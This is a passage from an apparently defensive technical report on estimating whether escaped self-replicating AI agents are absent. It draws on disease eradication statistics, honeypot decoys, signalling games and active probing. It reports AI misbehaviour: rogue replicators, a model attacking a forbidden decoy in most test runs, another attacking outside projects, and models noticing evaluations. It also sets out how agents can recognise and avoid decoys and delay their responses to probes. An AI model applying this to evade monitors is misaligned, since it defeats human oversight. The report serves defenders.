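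| Minimum population | Sensitivity after one month | Probability of absence after one silent month | Months needed for *S* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 0.02 | 0.51 | 114 |
| 10 copies | 0.18 | 0.55 | 12 |
| 115 copies | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | under 1 |

Each probability refers to a population of at least the stated size. A defender who has good evidence that there are fewer than 115 copies has hardly any evidence that there are fewer than ten, and ten may be enough for the population to grow back.

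In veterinary surveillance, the choice of minimum depends on the consequences of infection. According to *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country*, a country keeps its official disease-free status if it can show that at least 99.8% of herds are free of brucellosis. To leave a safety margin below the 0.2% limit, the study tested surveillance against infection in 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% of herds. For replicators, a sensible minimum might be the largest population that defenders could still remove before it did serious damage.

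Growth makes an undetected population easier to find. If a population of ten copies grows by 40% a month, defenders get about 109 chances to detect a copy in five months, which raises the sensitivity to 0.89. Getting as many chances from a constant population of ten would take almost a year, but the growing population reaches 54 copies by the end of the five months.

The formula fails badly when the chances of detection aren't independent. Copies in one lineage probably search for machines in similar ways, so if one copy never comes near a decoy, the others may not either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lineage searches only networks without decoys, and that otherwise each copy has a 4% chance of detection per month. The average chance is still 2%, but the sensitivity for 115 copies drops from 0.90 to 0.50, and the probability of absence from 0.91 to 0.66. A thousand copies, or several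 years without a detection, would not raise the sensitivity above 0.50. More decoys in the same networks wouldn't help, but adding a few to the networks that have none might.

### Declaring pests and diseases gone

Many eradication programmes still declare success after a fixed period without a detection. Ramsey and colleagues report that two years is a popular rule for animal pests, and three to five years for weeds. These rules ignore how much searching was done. They describe two alternatives: a programme can stop when the probability of absence passes a threshold, usually 95% or 99%, or when the cost of searching plus the expected cost of a false declaration is lowest. The second rule makes more sense in principle, but managers struggle to estimate the cost of a false declaration, and defenders against replicators would too.

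Even if each area is very likely to be clear, the probability that all of them are clear can be much lower. Ramsey and colleagues calculate that if a programme declares each of ten zones free at 95% probability, the probability that all ten are free is only about 60%. The same would apply to ten hosting companies that each reached 95% on their own networks, if their errors were independent.

*Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence* (Ward, Anderson and Barron, 2016) gives a full worked example. In October 2012, a team spread poisoned bait for Argentine ants over about three hectares at Schoolhouse Bay, on Kawau Island in New Zealand. The researchers then surveyed the bay four times, using hand searches, a trained sniffer dog and 500 vials baited with sausage meat and sugar, and found no Argentine ants. They set the minimum population at one infested square metre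 and started from a pessimistic prior whose most likely value was 0.25.

| Survey | Sensitivity | Probability of eradication afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 0.149 | 0.312 |
| October 2013 | 0.713 | 0.611 |
| November 2013 | 0.734 | 0.855 |
| February 2014 | 0.736 | 0.957 |

Each result becomes the prior for the next survey. For example, a prior of 0.611 and a sensitivity of 0.734 give 0.855.

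Ward and colleagues took the detection curve for the vials from trials with fire ants, another species, and adapted it for the dog and the human searchers. When they gave all three methods the same curve, the sensitivity of the March survey tripled to 0.448, but the final probability was almost unchanged at 0.951 because the three later surveys contributed most to it. This suggests that the result does not depend much on the detection curves, but it does not test whether the methods miss nests independently. A nest somewhere that all three methods tend to miss could have gone undetected in every survey. Houses were one such place, and Ward and colleagues excluded them from the result because only the residents had searched inside, informally.

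Malaria programmes face a problem closer to the defender's, because they start with passive reports. Nelli, Surendra and colleagues (2024), in *Freedom from infection*, modelled 46 health facilities in two Indonesian districts. One facility reported no malaria for three years but tested only one or two people a month, although it saw an average of 337 patients with fever. The model's estimate for the surrounding population varied between 0 and 150 infections per 10,000 people. For another facility that reported no cases but tested consistently, the probability of freedom from malaria approached 1 within a few months.

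In *Evidence-based decision making for malaria elimination* (2025), Stresman, Nelli and colleagues extended the method to 1,515 facilities in five countries, in areas that had reported no local cases for at least two years. They counted a facility as a success if the probability of freedom from malaria, defined as fewer than one case per 10,000 people, had stayed at 95% or higher for the latest 36 months. On routine reports alone, 389 facilities (25.7%) succeeded. Adding active case finding, in which health workers go out and test people, raised the number to 824 (54.4%), although the paper's abstract gives 841, which would be 55.5%.

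The active surveys tested 10,767 people and found no current infections. The number of successful facilities more than doubled because the evidence improved, not because there was less malaria. Much of the benefit came from choosing whom to test. In Peru, the team selected communities by their distance from a clinic, since people who live far from one are less likely to appear in routine reports. In Cabo Verde, the team looked for recent travellers to mainland Africa, who were more likely to have been exposed. Stresman and colleagues also tested for antibodies, which can reveal infections from the past year that a test for current infection would miss. For replicators, searching stored logs and old disk images for traces of copies could serve the same purpose.

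Good surveillance can also decline once a programme declares success. Nelli and colleagues report that Magelang, one of the Indonesian districts, reduced its testing after the authorities declared it malaria-free in 2014, and had a significant outbreak within a year. The other district, Kulon Progo, gained official recognition as malaria-free in 2022 and had an outbreak of about 52 cases a few months later. These outbreaks don't prove the declarations were wrong at the time, because travellers may have brought the parasite back.

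### A test on polio in Nigeria

Researchers can rarely check a probability of absence against the truth. Nigeria is an exception, because polio appeared to be gone there twice and was really gone only the second time. After July 2014, the country detected no wild poliovirus for two years, and the World Health Organization removed it from the list of endemic countries in 2015. In July 2016, two children in the north-eastern state of Borno became paralysed, and genetic analysis showed the virus had been spreading undetected for years.

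In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong the evidence from this silence had been. They used a scenario tree, which splits detection into steps and multiplies their probabilities. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes scenario trees as the current reference method for complex surveillance systems. Doctors can discover an infection through paralysis only if it causes paralysis, which about 0.5% of infections do. Someone then has to report the patient (about 90%), a clinic has to take adequate stool samples, and a laboratory has to find the virus (97%). Together, these steps catch about 0.4% of infections. Sewage sampling can detect infections without symptoms, but it covered only about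 3% of the population in the average district.

Nationally, the monthly sensitivity for detecting at least one infection per 100,000 children under 15 in at least one of Nigeria's 774 districts was between 5% and 9%. With a prior centred on 0.5, the probability of freedom from the virus after 23 silent months was 85.2%. The simple formula gives a similar result, since 7% a month for 23 months yields a total sensitivity of about 0.81 and a probability of 84%. The virus was still present after that first silence, but it had gone by August 2020, when the probability after the second silence had reached 98.2%.

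Nightingale and colleagues consider both results consistent with what happened, since the first was below the usual 95% threshold and the second above it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because two outcomes in one country cannot show that estimates of 85% are right 85% of the time. The result also depends on the minimum population. With a minimum of one infection per 10,000, the probability would have passed 95% after about 12 months, while the virus was still spreading. They defend their stricter minimum partly on the grounds that it fits the known history, so that history isn't a fully independent test of it.

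They also describe an earlier model that shows what happens when an analyst overestimates sensitivity. Using data up to March 2015, the model estimated an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated, and a probability of more than 99% that, if it had survived, a case would appear by the end of the year. No case appeared. An analyst who trusted both figures would have raised the probability of elimination to at least 99.8% by the end of 2015, seven months before the virus resurfaced.

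The virus had survived where surveillance was weakest. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that polio workers could not operate effectively in about half of Borno's settlements and did not work at all in areas held by insurgents. National indicators barely showed this gap, because most Nigerian districts were reporting paralysis at ten or more times the target rate. According to Forbi, Musa and colleagues (2023), in *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, many people in the programme had thought the cut-off populations were too small and scattered to sustain the virus. Satellite images from December 2016 suggested that about 468,800 children under five were trapped in those areas.

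The programme then looked for ways into these areas. Residents with mobile phones reported suspected cases and guided parents to places where health workers could safely take samples. This did more to make the later absence of detected cases informative than extra samples from well-covered districts could have.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI replicators

These calculations depend on several conditions, and AI replicators meet few of them reliably.

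| Condition | How eradication programmes meet it | Does it hold for AI replicators? |
|---|---|---|
| Known coverage | They map search paths, clinics and districts | Possibly within one organisation, but not across the internet |
| Measured sensitivity | They run detection trials and check laboratory error rates | Only if trials used agents like those at large |
| A meaningful minimum size | They choose it from biology or from the cost of an outbreak | Partly: defenders can choose one, but a single copy may be able to start again |
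| No false alarms | They confirm each positive result | Yes for a working copy that investigators have traced, no for an alert |
| Independent chances | They combine methods that fail for different reasons | Doubtful, because copies of one agent tend to behave alike |
| Little reintroduction | They work on islands or far from other outbreaks | No, while new agents can still escape |
| A target that does not hide on purpose | Ants and viruses do not plan | Not a safe assumption |

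Coverage is the condition defenders can do most about. A cloud provider has a list of its own machines and can work out which would have brought a replicator close to a decoy, so it could reasonably publish a probability of absence for its own network. On the wider internet, researchers can count some likely hosts, such as the 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, but they can't see most machines on private networks. Those networks are the defender's equivalent of insurgent-held Borno, and untouched decoys elsewhere provide little evidence about them.

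Sensitivity is harder to get. The 2% chance per copy was invented, and a real value would have to come from trials with test agents whose activity the defender already knows. Values borrowed from other species worked tolerably for ants because small nests of different species forage over similarly short distances. It is much less clear that a cryptocurrency-mining agent like Skynet and an escaped research model would look for machines in the same places.

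The chance of reintroduction limits how strongly untouched decoys can support absence, however long they stay untouched. Nightingale and colleagues assumed a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per month that the virus would return to Nigeria, because the remaining endemic countries were far away. Suppose that decoys have a sensitivity of 0.20 a month and that a new replicator population of the minimum size also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each month. The probability of absence then levels off at about 99.6%. If the chance of a new population is 2% a month, it levels off at about 92%. The agent escapes of 2026 and the steady release of more capable models make the 2% figure at least worth considering.

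Even animals don't fully meet the last condition. Some survive eradication campaigns because they are wary of traps, and Ramsey and colleagues recommend adding methods that don't require the animal to touch anything, such as cameras or tests for traces of DNA. Replicators could avoid detection more deliberately. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, notes that attack agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them. If replicators do this, the decoys' true sensitivity may be far below what a defender measured on agents that touched them.

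## What changes when agents expect decoys

An agent that expects decoys might recognise one and avoid it, or it might refuse every offer that could be a decoy, including real ones. Either way, the defender records no contact, as it would if there were no replicators.

### The limit on what silence can prove

The recognition probability, *a*, is the probability that a population identifies a type of decoy and avoids it. Assume for now that all copies in a population have this ability or none do, perhaps because they run on the same model and inherit the same notes. A population that recognises the decoys never touches them. One that doesn't recognise them still escapes detection with probability 1 − *S*, where *S* is the surveillance sensitivity. With false alarms ruled out as before, the likelihood ratio of no contact is

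$$\frac{P(\text{no contact} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{no contact} \mid \text{absent})} = a + (1-a)(1-S)$$

The lower this ratio, the more strongly silence indicates absence. Adding decoys raises *S* and shrinks the second term towards zero, but it does not change the first term, so the ratio never falls below *a*. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of absence therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 + *a*).

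| Recognition probability | Probability of absence, *S* = 0.90 | *S* = 0.99 | Limit for any number of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

At a recognition probability of 0.3, a defender could deploy ten times as many decoys of the same type and still not exceed 0.77.

The limit exists only because the copies either all recognise the decoys or all fail to. If each of 115 copies had its own 30% chance of recognising decoys, and the others kept the earlier 2% monthly chance of detection, one month's sensitivity would drop from 0.90 to 0.80. A second month would raise it to 0.96. The defender can therefore make up for recognition by individual copies by probing for longer, but if the whole population recognises the decoys, some conclusions can't be supported however long the probing continues.

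The possibility that agents recognise decoys weakens the evidence from a contact much less than the evidence from silence. A population that recognises the decoys produces the same observations as no population, so if this happens with probability *a*, any likelihood ratio *R* becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*R*. In an earlier example, a contact that led investigators to a working copy on a hijacked server had a ratio of 41. With *a* = 0.3, the ratio falls to 29, and the contact raises the probability of a replicator population from 1% to 23%, rather than to 29%.

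### Different decoys and shared knowledge

If a population recognises each of three types of decoy independently with probability 0.3, it recognises all three with probability 0.027. The limit then rises from 0.77 to 0.97, if each type is very likely to detect a population that doesn't recognise it. But if any population that recognises one type recognises them all, three types are no better than one.

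Even a small chance of shared knowledge removes much of the gain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the population has a guide to all three types. Otherwise it recognises each type independently with probability 0.22, which keeps the overall chance of recognising each type at 0.3. The chance that it recognises all three is then 0.11, and the limit is 0.90. Adding more types that the guide also covers could not raise the limit above 0.91.

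A guide can make a large difference. According to *Say Shibboleth*, an AI agent built for security testing correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases on its own and in 97% when its prompt contained clues. This required no better model, and one lineage could copy such a guide from another within seconds. The two figures are not estimates of *a*, because they measure success on individual honeypots whose designs are public. They do suggest that defenders may need to count a fake server and a fake database built from the same public toolkit as a single type of decoy if one document describes both.

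### AI attackers and simulated applications

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of AI attackers against decoys. Its decoys imitated 16 web applications, including a forum and a shopping cart, and an inexpensive language model wrote each reply. Four AI attackers each received a concrete goal, such as deleting a database table. Their instructions said that they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave. The attackers also faced real versions of the same applications, which showed how often they mistook a real system for a decoy.

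On average, the attackers identified 24% of the decoys run by language models. They identified simpler, rule-based decoys far more often. But using a language model doesn't guarantee a convincing decoy. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, identified an existing toolkit's AI-run decoy 99% of the time, slightly more often than the toolkit's rule-based version.

Some of these identifications were little better than guesses. In one comparison, Gemini CLI flagged 33% of the decoys and 26% of the real applications, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The false alarms seem to have prevented few successful attacks, since it still exploited 86% of the real applications that had a vulnerability. Most of them must have been on secure applications or have come after the attack had succeeded.

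The recognition rates also overstate *a*, because the attackers had to use a decoy before they could judge it. They sent an average of 30.7 requests to the rule-based decoys, which they recognised easily, and 78.5 to the ones run by language models. A single request would have been enough to trigger an alert. Recognition after that point still hurts the defender, because a visitor that leaves early provides less evidence of what it is and may warn other copies.

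Trying to get that evidence can expose a decoy. Vero and colleagues instructed some decoys to slip commands to any visitor that seemed to be an AI, much as Reworr and Volkov's servers did. Recognition of the decoys rose from 24% to 50%, and the average visit shortened to 49.1 requests. When the decoys instead tried to convince visitors that the application was secure, visits lengthened to 101.9 requests, but recognition still rose to 45%. A defender may therefore have to choose between a decoy that attracts many contacts and one that reveals more about each visitor.

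Every attacker in these tests had an assigned target and a reason to keep trying. Vero and colleagues note that their results don't extend to untargeted attacks on many systems at once. A replicator looking for machines would probably behave more like that, and could lose very little by abandoning a server it suspected was a decoy.

### People who knew about the decoys

Experiments with human attackers can separate the effect of decoys from the effect of expecting them. In the Tularosa Study, professional security testers each spent a day working alone to attack an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys. The researchers warned some testers in each group that "There may be deception on the network". *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues,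 2021) analysed the results for 123 testers, including 60 who faced decoys.

| Result for participants who faced decoys | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes until the first decoy alert | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Average alerts for any traffic to a decoy | 12,677 | 17,903 |
| Average alerts for concentrated probing of one decoy | 892 | 711 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |
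| Average attacks on real machines with the most common exploit | 2.90 | 0.87 |

All 60 participants, including the 30 who had been warned about the deception, set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. The warned group did so sooner, and some participants had gone looking for the deception. Because the warned group was small, the true avoidance rate among warned people could still be as high as about 10%. The decoys were also hard to avoid because they made up half the network, a far larger share than on the internet, and anyone who scanned the whole network would touch them.

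The warning did reduce the deeper contact that investigators need most, such as login attempts. If it also halved each copy's monthly chance of detection from 2% to 1%, the sensitivity for 115 copies would fall from 0.90 to 0.69, and a second month of monitoring would bring it back to 0.90. Such caution would weaken detection much less than if every copy recognized the decoys.

The finding about light contact is less certain. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes Ferguson-Walter's thesis on the same study, which found that participants who were not warned triggered more of every kind of light-contact alert. The thesis and the later paper used different statistical tests, which may partly explain the difference. In both, the warning reduced concentrated probing.

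Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys, although the decoys were crude and no attack on them could succeed. The same person, who had received the warning, also mistook several real machines for decoys and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that participants had only a day and faced no real consequences, and that attackers with something to lose would probably try harder to avoid decoys.

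### Survivors of trapping

Trap-wary animals that survive eradication campaigns may be cautious by temperament or may have learned to be. For example, a rat that survives a sickening dose of poison tends to avoid that bait afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of an island's 100 rats have a 50% chance of being caught each month and the other 20, which are wary, have a 2% chance. Ignoring births, about 19 rats remain after six months, and 18 of them are wary.

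A similar effect applies to defenders who have never caught anything. Suppose the recognition probability is 0.3 and decoys with a sensitivity of 0.90 detect nothing for a month. If a population exists, the probability that it recognises the decoys is now 0.3/0.37, or 81%, because a population that didn't recognise them would probably have touched one. A second month without detections therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the first, and raises the probability of absence only from 0.73 to 0.77. After one good search, a defender gains more from using a different type of decoy than from repeating the search. Pest controllers add cameras to their traps for a similar reason.

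Defenders who watch their decoys without removing any copies cause no selection, but the copies can still learn to recognise decoys. If one copy recognises a decoy, leaves, and records what it saw in the notes that later copies inherit, the recognition probability rises.

### The cost of refusing

An agent can avoid decoys without being able to recognise them. Suppose it finds a server that it could take over. Let *d* be its estimate of the probability that the server is a decoy, *V* what it gains from a real server and *L* what it loses if a decoy catches it. Taking the server is worthwhile on average if

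$$(1-d)V > dL$$

The agent should therefore refuse whenever *d* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *L*). If the loss from being caught (*L*) is 20 times the value of a server (*V*), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

At this ratio, one decoy for every 20 real servers is enough to reach the threshold, if agents know the proportion and cannot tell decoys from real servers. The 175,000 exposed Ollama servers would need 8,750 decoys, which is a large number but not an absurd one, since many decoys are just small programs.

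Unconvincing decoys lose most of this effect because agents can recognize and avoid them. Gemini CLI's results in *Honeyval* give a rough idea of how much realism matters. If an agent flagged 33% of decoys and 26% of real servers as decoys and took only the rest, defenders would need 55 decoys per 1,000 real servers to deter it. If it flagged 99% of decoys, the rate for the existing toolkit, they would need 3,700.

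The ratio of *L* to *V* will differ between agents. A lineage that shares distinctive software could lose most of its copies if defenders learned what to search for from catching one, while a lineage whose copies have little in common might lose only the copy that was caught. An agent about to lose its last machine has little to lose and much to gain from a new one. Careful, well-supplied lineages would therefore refuse first, and the contacts that defenders still record would come increasingly from careless or desperate agents.

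If agents refuse every server of this kind, they never touch the decoys among them. Silence from the decoys then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence that agents are absent. Decoys can still slow a population's growth by deterring agents from using exposed servers, even if they detect nothing. If giving up those servers cut growth from 40% to 10% a month, the population would multiply about threefold over a year instead of more than fiftyfold. But the decoys' owner cannot tell from the silence whether they deterred a population or none existed.

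### Decoys as a signalling game

Game theorists describe this contest as a signalling game. The defender (the sender) knows which machines are decoys and chooses what to show the agent (the receiver), which then decides whether to take over a machine.

In *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, Carroll and Grosu (2011) model a defender who can disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. The first disguise helps with detection, while the second protects real machines by making an attacker judge them more likely to be decoys. Carroll and Grosu look for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone and the attacker updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

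In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) give the receiver (here, the agent) an imperfect detector that is more likely to raise an alarm when the sender (the defender) is deceiving than when it is honest. They prove that the game has no equilibrium in which appearances fully reveal the truth. If every decoy looked like a decoy, agents would avoid them all, and the defender would do better by disguising them. In some equilibria, decoys and real machines look alike, so the agent can rely only on its detector and the proportion of decoys. The estimate of 55 decoys per 1,000 servers used the same reasoning.

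They found that the deceiver sometimes benefits when the receiver has an accurate detector. A made-up example shows how this could happen with decoys. Suppose 6% of servers are decoys and the threshold is 4.8%. An agent without a detector refuses them all, and the defender learns nothing. Now give the agent a detector that flags half of the decoys and 5% of the real servers. Only 3.2% of the unflagged servers are decoys, so the agent starts taking them and touches half of the decoys it finds. This helps a defender who wants evidence but hurts one who wants to protect the servers, because the agent now takes 95% of the real ones it finds.

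*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) lets the defender choose the proportion of honeypots and finds three kinds of equilibrium, depending on that proportion. If replicators responded similarly, adding a few decoys might make no difference until the proportion of decoys reached a critical level.

These models assume that both sides know the proportion of decoys and what each outcome is worth to the other. But a defender cannot look up *L* and *V* for a replicator, and an agent may be badly wrong about the proportion of decoys. The models are therefore more useful for showing which changes might backfire than for choosing how many decoys to use.

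### Models that notice tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It provides the closest available evidence on whether AI agents suspect a trap without being told to expect one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a decoy test the company developed after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI selected the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

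Astra may have learned to respect the limits of its task, or it may have suspected the test. In its written reasoning during this test, Astra often considered how OpenAI would evaluate it, mostly by asking whether the task was impossible on purpose. Sol also reasoned about how the decoy was built, yet it attacked in more than half of its runs. An agent can therefore suspect a decoy without avoiding it, and *a* requires both suspicion and avoidance. OpenAI says that Astra's lack of attacks does not show that it would respect every boundary in real use.

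In a simulation based on the company's own coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found it in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The older GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at very high effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this much awareness and only three days of testing. This matches the recognition limit, because good behaviour is weak evidence if a misaligned model would also have noticed the test and behaved well.

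One remedy is to look only at runs where the model shows no suspicion. When OpenAI did this in the coding simulation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all runs. But a model may be suspicious without writing it down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its model Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized".

Suspicion can also make an agent more likely to interact with a decoy, because an agent that believes nothing around it is real may see no reason to leave the decoy alone. UK AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, often while considering that the environment might be simulated. The institute does not yet know how much this suspicion influenced the attacks.

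None of these percentages can be used as a value for *a*, because a test environment is entirely artificial, whereas a decoy on the internet is one fake among many real machines. The tested models also weren't replicators trying to survive. But if newer models continue to notice more tests than older ones, a recognition probability measured on last year's agents will probably be too low for this year's.

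### Whether to announce the decoys

Advocates of honeypots for rogue agents disagree about whether to discuss them in public. Those who favor secrecy argue that public discussions end up in models' training data. A published list of decoys could give every later lineage the same knowledge and so raise the recognition probability for many types at once. Researchers still need to learn from each other's designs, but they could announce only that they run a decoy and share the details privately.

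Supporters of publicising decoys argue that even a rumour of them might slow a replicator down, because agents that suspect a decoy waste effort checking offers or refuse them. If the decoys varied widely in quality, an agent that had seen through the obvious ones still couldn't know what the best ones looked like.

The Tularosa results give some support to announcing the use of decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argue that decoys can work better when attackers know about them, contrary to the usual view that deception must stay hidden. Participants who faced decoys and had been warned made the least progress on several measures. The evidence for warning of decoys without deploying any is much weaker. The 28 participants who received only the warning did not differ significantly from those who had neither, although some blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist.

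The wording of an announcement may matter too. In an earlier pilot study, participants who had been told to expect decoy systems began more slowly. The vaguer warning in the main study seems to have prompted participants to look for the deception. Both groups were assigned to one network and couldn't go elsewhere. A replicator usually can, so these experiments show more about delaying an attacker than about deterring one.

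Much of the disagreement comes from conflating news that decoys exist with details of how they work. The news raises *d*, the agent's estimate of the probability that any given offer is a trap, while the details raise *a*. A defender who wants deterrence should therefore announce that decoys exist without revealing how they work.

Keeping some decoys secret does not fully preserve detection, because an agent that avoids all exposed servers after an announcement will also avoid the secret decoys that imitate them. Defenders could instead announce one kind of decoy, such as exposed servers, and keep another kind secret, such as bait credentials. This works only if the announcement does not also make agents wary of stolen credentials.

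The choice also affects what defenders do after an agent contacts a decoy. Watching quietly protects the decoy and avoids selecting for agents that can recognise it, but gives other agents no sign that decoys are dangerous. Removing the agent and publicising the removal makes the threat from decoys more credible, but surviving agents may learn what to avoid.

Keeping decoys secret seems better while nobody knows whether a replicator population exists. If an announcement made replicators avoid decoys, untouched decoys would be almost worthless as evidence that there are no replicators. Once investigators have traced a population, they depend less on that evidence, and announcing the decoys to slow the population's growth may be worth losing it.

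## Probing by intervention and calibration with known agents

An agent that refuses every suspicious offer never touches a decoy, but it still depends on the machines and passwords it already uses. In active probing, the defender takes some of these away, or makes them harder to get, at randomly chosen times or places. The defender then compares the result with what happens in places left untouched as controls.

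### Random changes and untouched controls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 organisations agree to revoke passwords and access keys that have leaked onto the internet. Half, chosen by lot, revoke every leaked credential on the same day, and the other half wait. An agent that was using a revoked key has to find another way in or move to another machine. For a week, the defenders count the networks in which a visitor tries several credentials and then starts a language model on a machine that has never run one. They find this in 9 of the networks that revoked credentials and in 2 of those that waited.

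Because the organisations drew lots, only the revocation or chance can explain the gap between 9 and 2. But replicators may not be the cause, because human criminals also look for new keys when they lose stolen ones. Suppose that criminals and the organisations' own engineers would produce about 3 such cases after a revocation, and that a replicator population would add 7. If the cases are independent, finding 9 has a likelihood ratio of 46 in favour of a population. Finding only 3 would have a ratio of 0.034, or about 30 to 1 against a population. Defenders can't estimate the figure of 3 from the controls, where nobody revoked anything, so they would have to investigate a sample of cases.

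Tightening access to rented compute works better as a probe when the times are randomized rather than the places. A company that rents out graphics processors could demand new proof of identity in four randomly chosen weeks out of eight, and count the accounts that holders abandon each week with work still running. There are 70 ways to choose the four weeks, so if the demand has no effect, there is a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) that the chosen weeks will have the four highest counts. This calculation needs no assumption about how much the counts normally vary, but it requires each week's effect to end before the next week begins. Random timing also prevents agents from preparing for the check, as it does with random audits.

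Choosing at random which places get an intervention is a problem because agents can move between them. Suppose each half of a company's data centres has 100 copies. If the company tightens access in one half and 40 copies move to the other, the counts become 60 and 140. The difference of 80 would still show that something reacted, but it would double the estimate of how much, because only 40 copies moved.

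### What it costs to show no response

A population could accept its losses and show no response, but it can survive this way only if it grows fast enough. Suppose revocations cut off 10% of the copies each month and the others carry on as before. A population that would otherwise grow by 40% a month still grows by 26%, and multiplies 16-fold in a year instead of 57-fold. But under the growth rule used earlier for incident counts, agents that had become twenty times quieter grew by just under 5% a month. With these revocations, they would shrink by about 5.5% a month and lose half their number in a year. The quiet lineages that incident counts are most likely to miss are therefore the least able to survive without responding to revocations.

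Agents could also respond late. If copies that lose access wait 30 days on average before they look for a replacement, only about 21% will start looking within a week. The waiting copies do nothing useful in the meantime. A defender who watches for 60 days will see about 86% of the responses, but must leave the controls untouched for that long.

Some criminal software already responds late. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, studied botnets whose infected machines, or bots, pass commands to each other instead of relying on a central server. In one of these botnets, Zeus, bots tried their backup channels only after seven days without an update, so a week-long experiment would have ended just as they began to react.

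Finally, agents could change machines all the time, so that revoking their access caused no additional movement, but each move would give someone another chance to notice them. If 10% of copies lost access each month, a copy that moved every week would move over forty times as often as one that moved only when it lost access.

These interventions harm only agents that need the affected resource. A population that never uses leaked credentials will not respond when they are revoked. If there is a 30% chance that a population never uses them, the likelihood ratio of no response cannot fall below 0.3, the same limit as for decoys that agents recognize with probability 0.3.

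### Timing a recovery

An intervention also lets defenders measure directly how quickly a population recovers, instead of inferring it from random fluctuations. They know when the disturbance happened, and the controls show how large it was. If the gap between the two halves shrinks from *x*₀ to *x*ₜ over a time *t*, the return rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{x_0}{x_t}$$

Suppose each half normally produces 200 reports a month and an intervention reduces one half to 120, a gap of 40%. If that half is back to 160 a month later, the gap has halved and the recovery rate λ is 0.69 a month. If it has only reached 128, λ is 0.11 and the gap would take more than six months to halve. According to the theory of critical slowing down, a fall in λ from 0.69 to 0.11 would suggest that the population was getting closer to collapse.

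This comparison still works if public interest changes equally in both halves. If twice as many people report incidents everywhere, the counts become 320 and 400 and the gap is still 20%. The gap would be misleading if interest changed in only one half, which could easily happen if the revocation itself prompts owners to look harder.

It also needs many reports. With 200 reports a month, the fast and slow recoveries differ by 32 reports, while chance variation in the disturbed half is about 12. With 20 a month, they would differ by about 3, less than the chance variation of about 4.

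Rossow and colleagues ran a small version of this test on real botnets by cutting individual bots off from their neighbours. Bots that others could contact recovered quickly, because their former neighbours still had their addresses and contacted them. Bots behind firewalls or home routers could remain isolated forever unless they had a backup channel. An average over both kinds would have hidden this difference. Because the team disturbed only one bot at a time, the test doesn't show how fast a whole network would recover.

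### Calibration with test agents

Defenders can calibrate a probe by running known test agents in a closed replica of the monitored environment and measuring the probe's sensitivity, which is the share of agents it detects. The replica must have no route to the internet, because a test agent that escaped could start a real population.

If the probe detects 12 of 20 test agents, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If the true sensitivity were 36%, the probe would detect 12 or more agents only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, the probe would detect 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the probe detected the same share of 80 agents, the interval would narrow to roughly 48% to 71%.

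The interval accounts only for sampling error among agents like those in the test. Agents outside the test may be warier. If they respond half as often as the test agents, the true sensitivity is 30%, which lies outside the interval. The error grows as the defender repeats the probe. The table assumes that the prior probability of absence is 0.5 and that repeated probes are independent.

| Sensitivity of each probe | Probability of absence after one probe without a detection | After four |
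|---|---|---|
| 81% (top of the interval) | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| 60% (estimate) | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 36% (bottom of the interval) | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 30% (warier agents) | 0.59 | 0.81 |

A defender who trusted the calibration would report a 98% probability of absence when 81% was justified.

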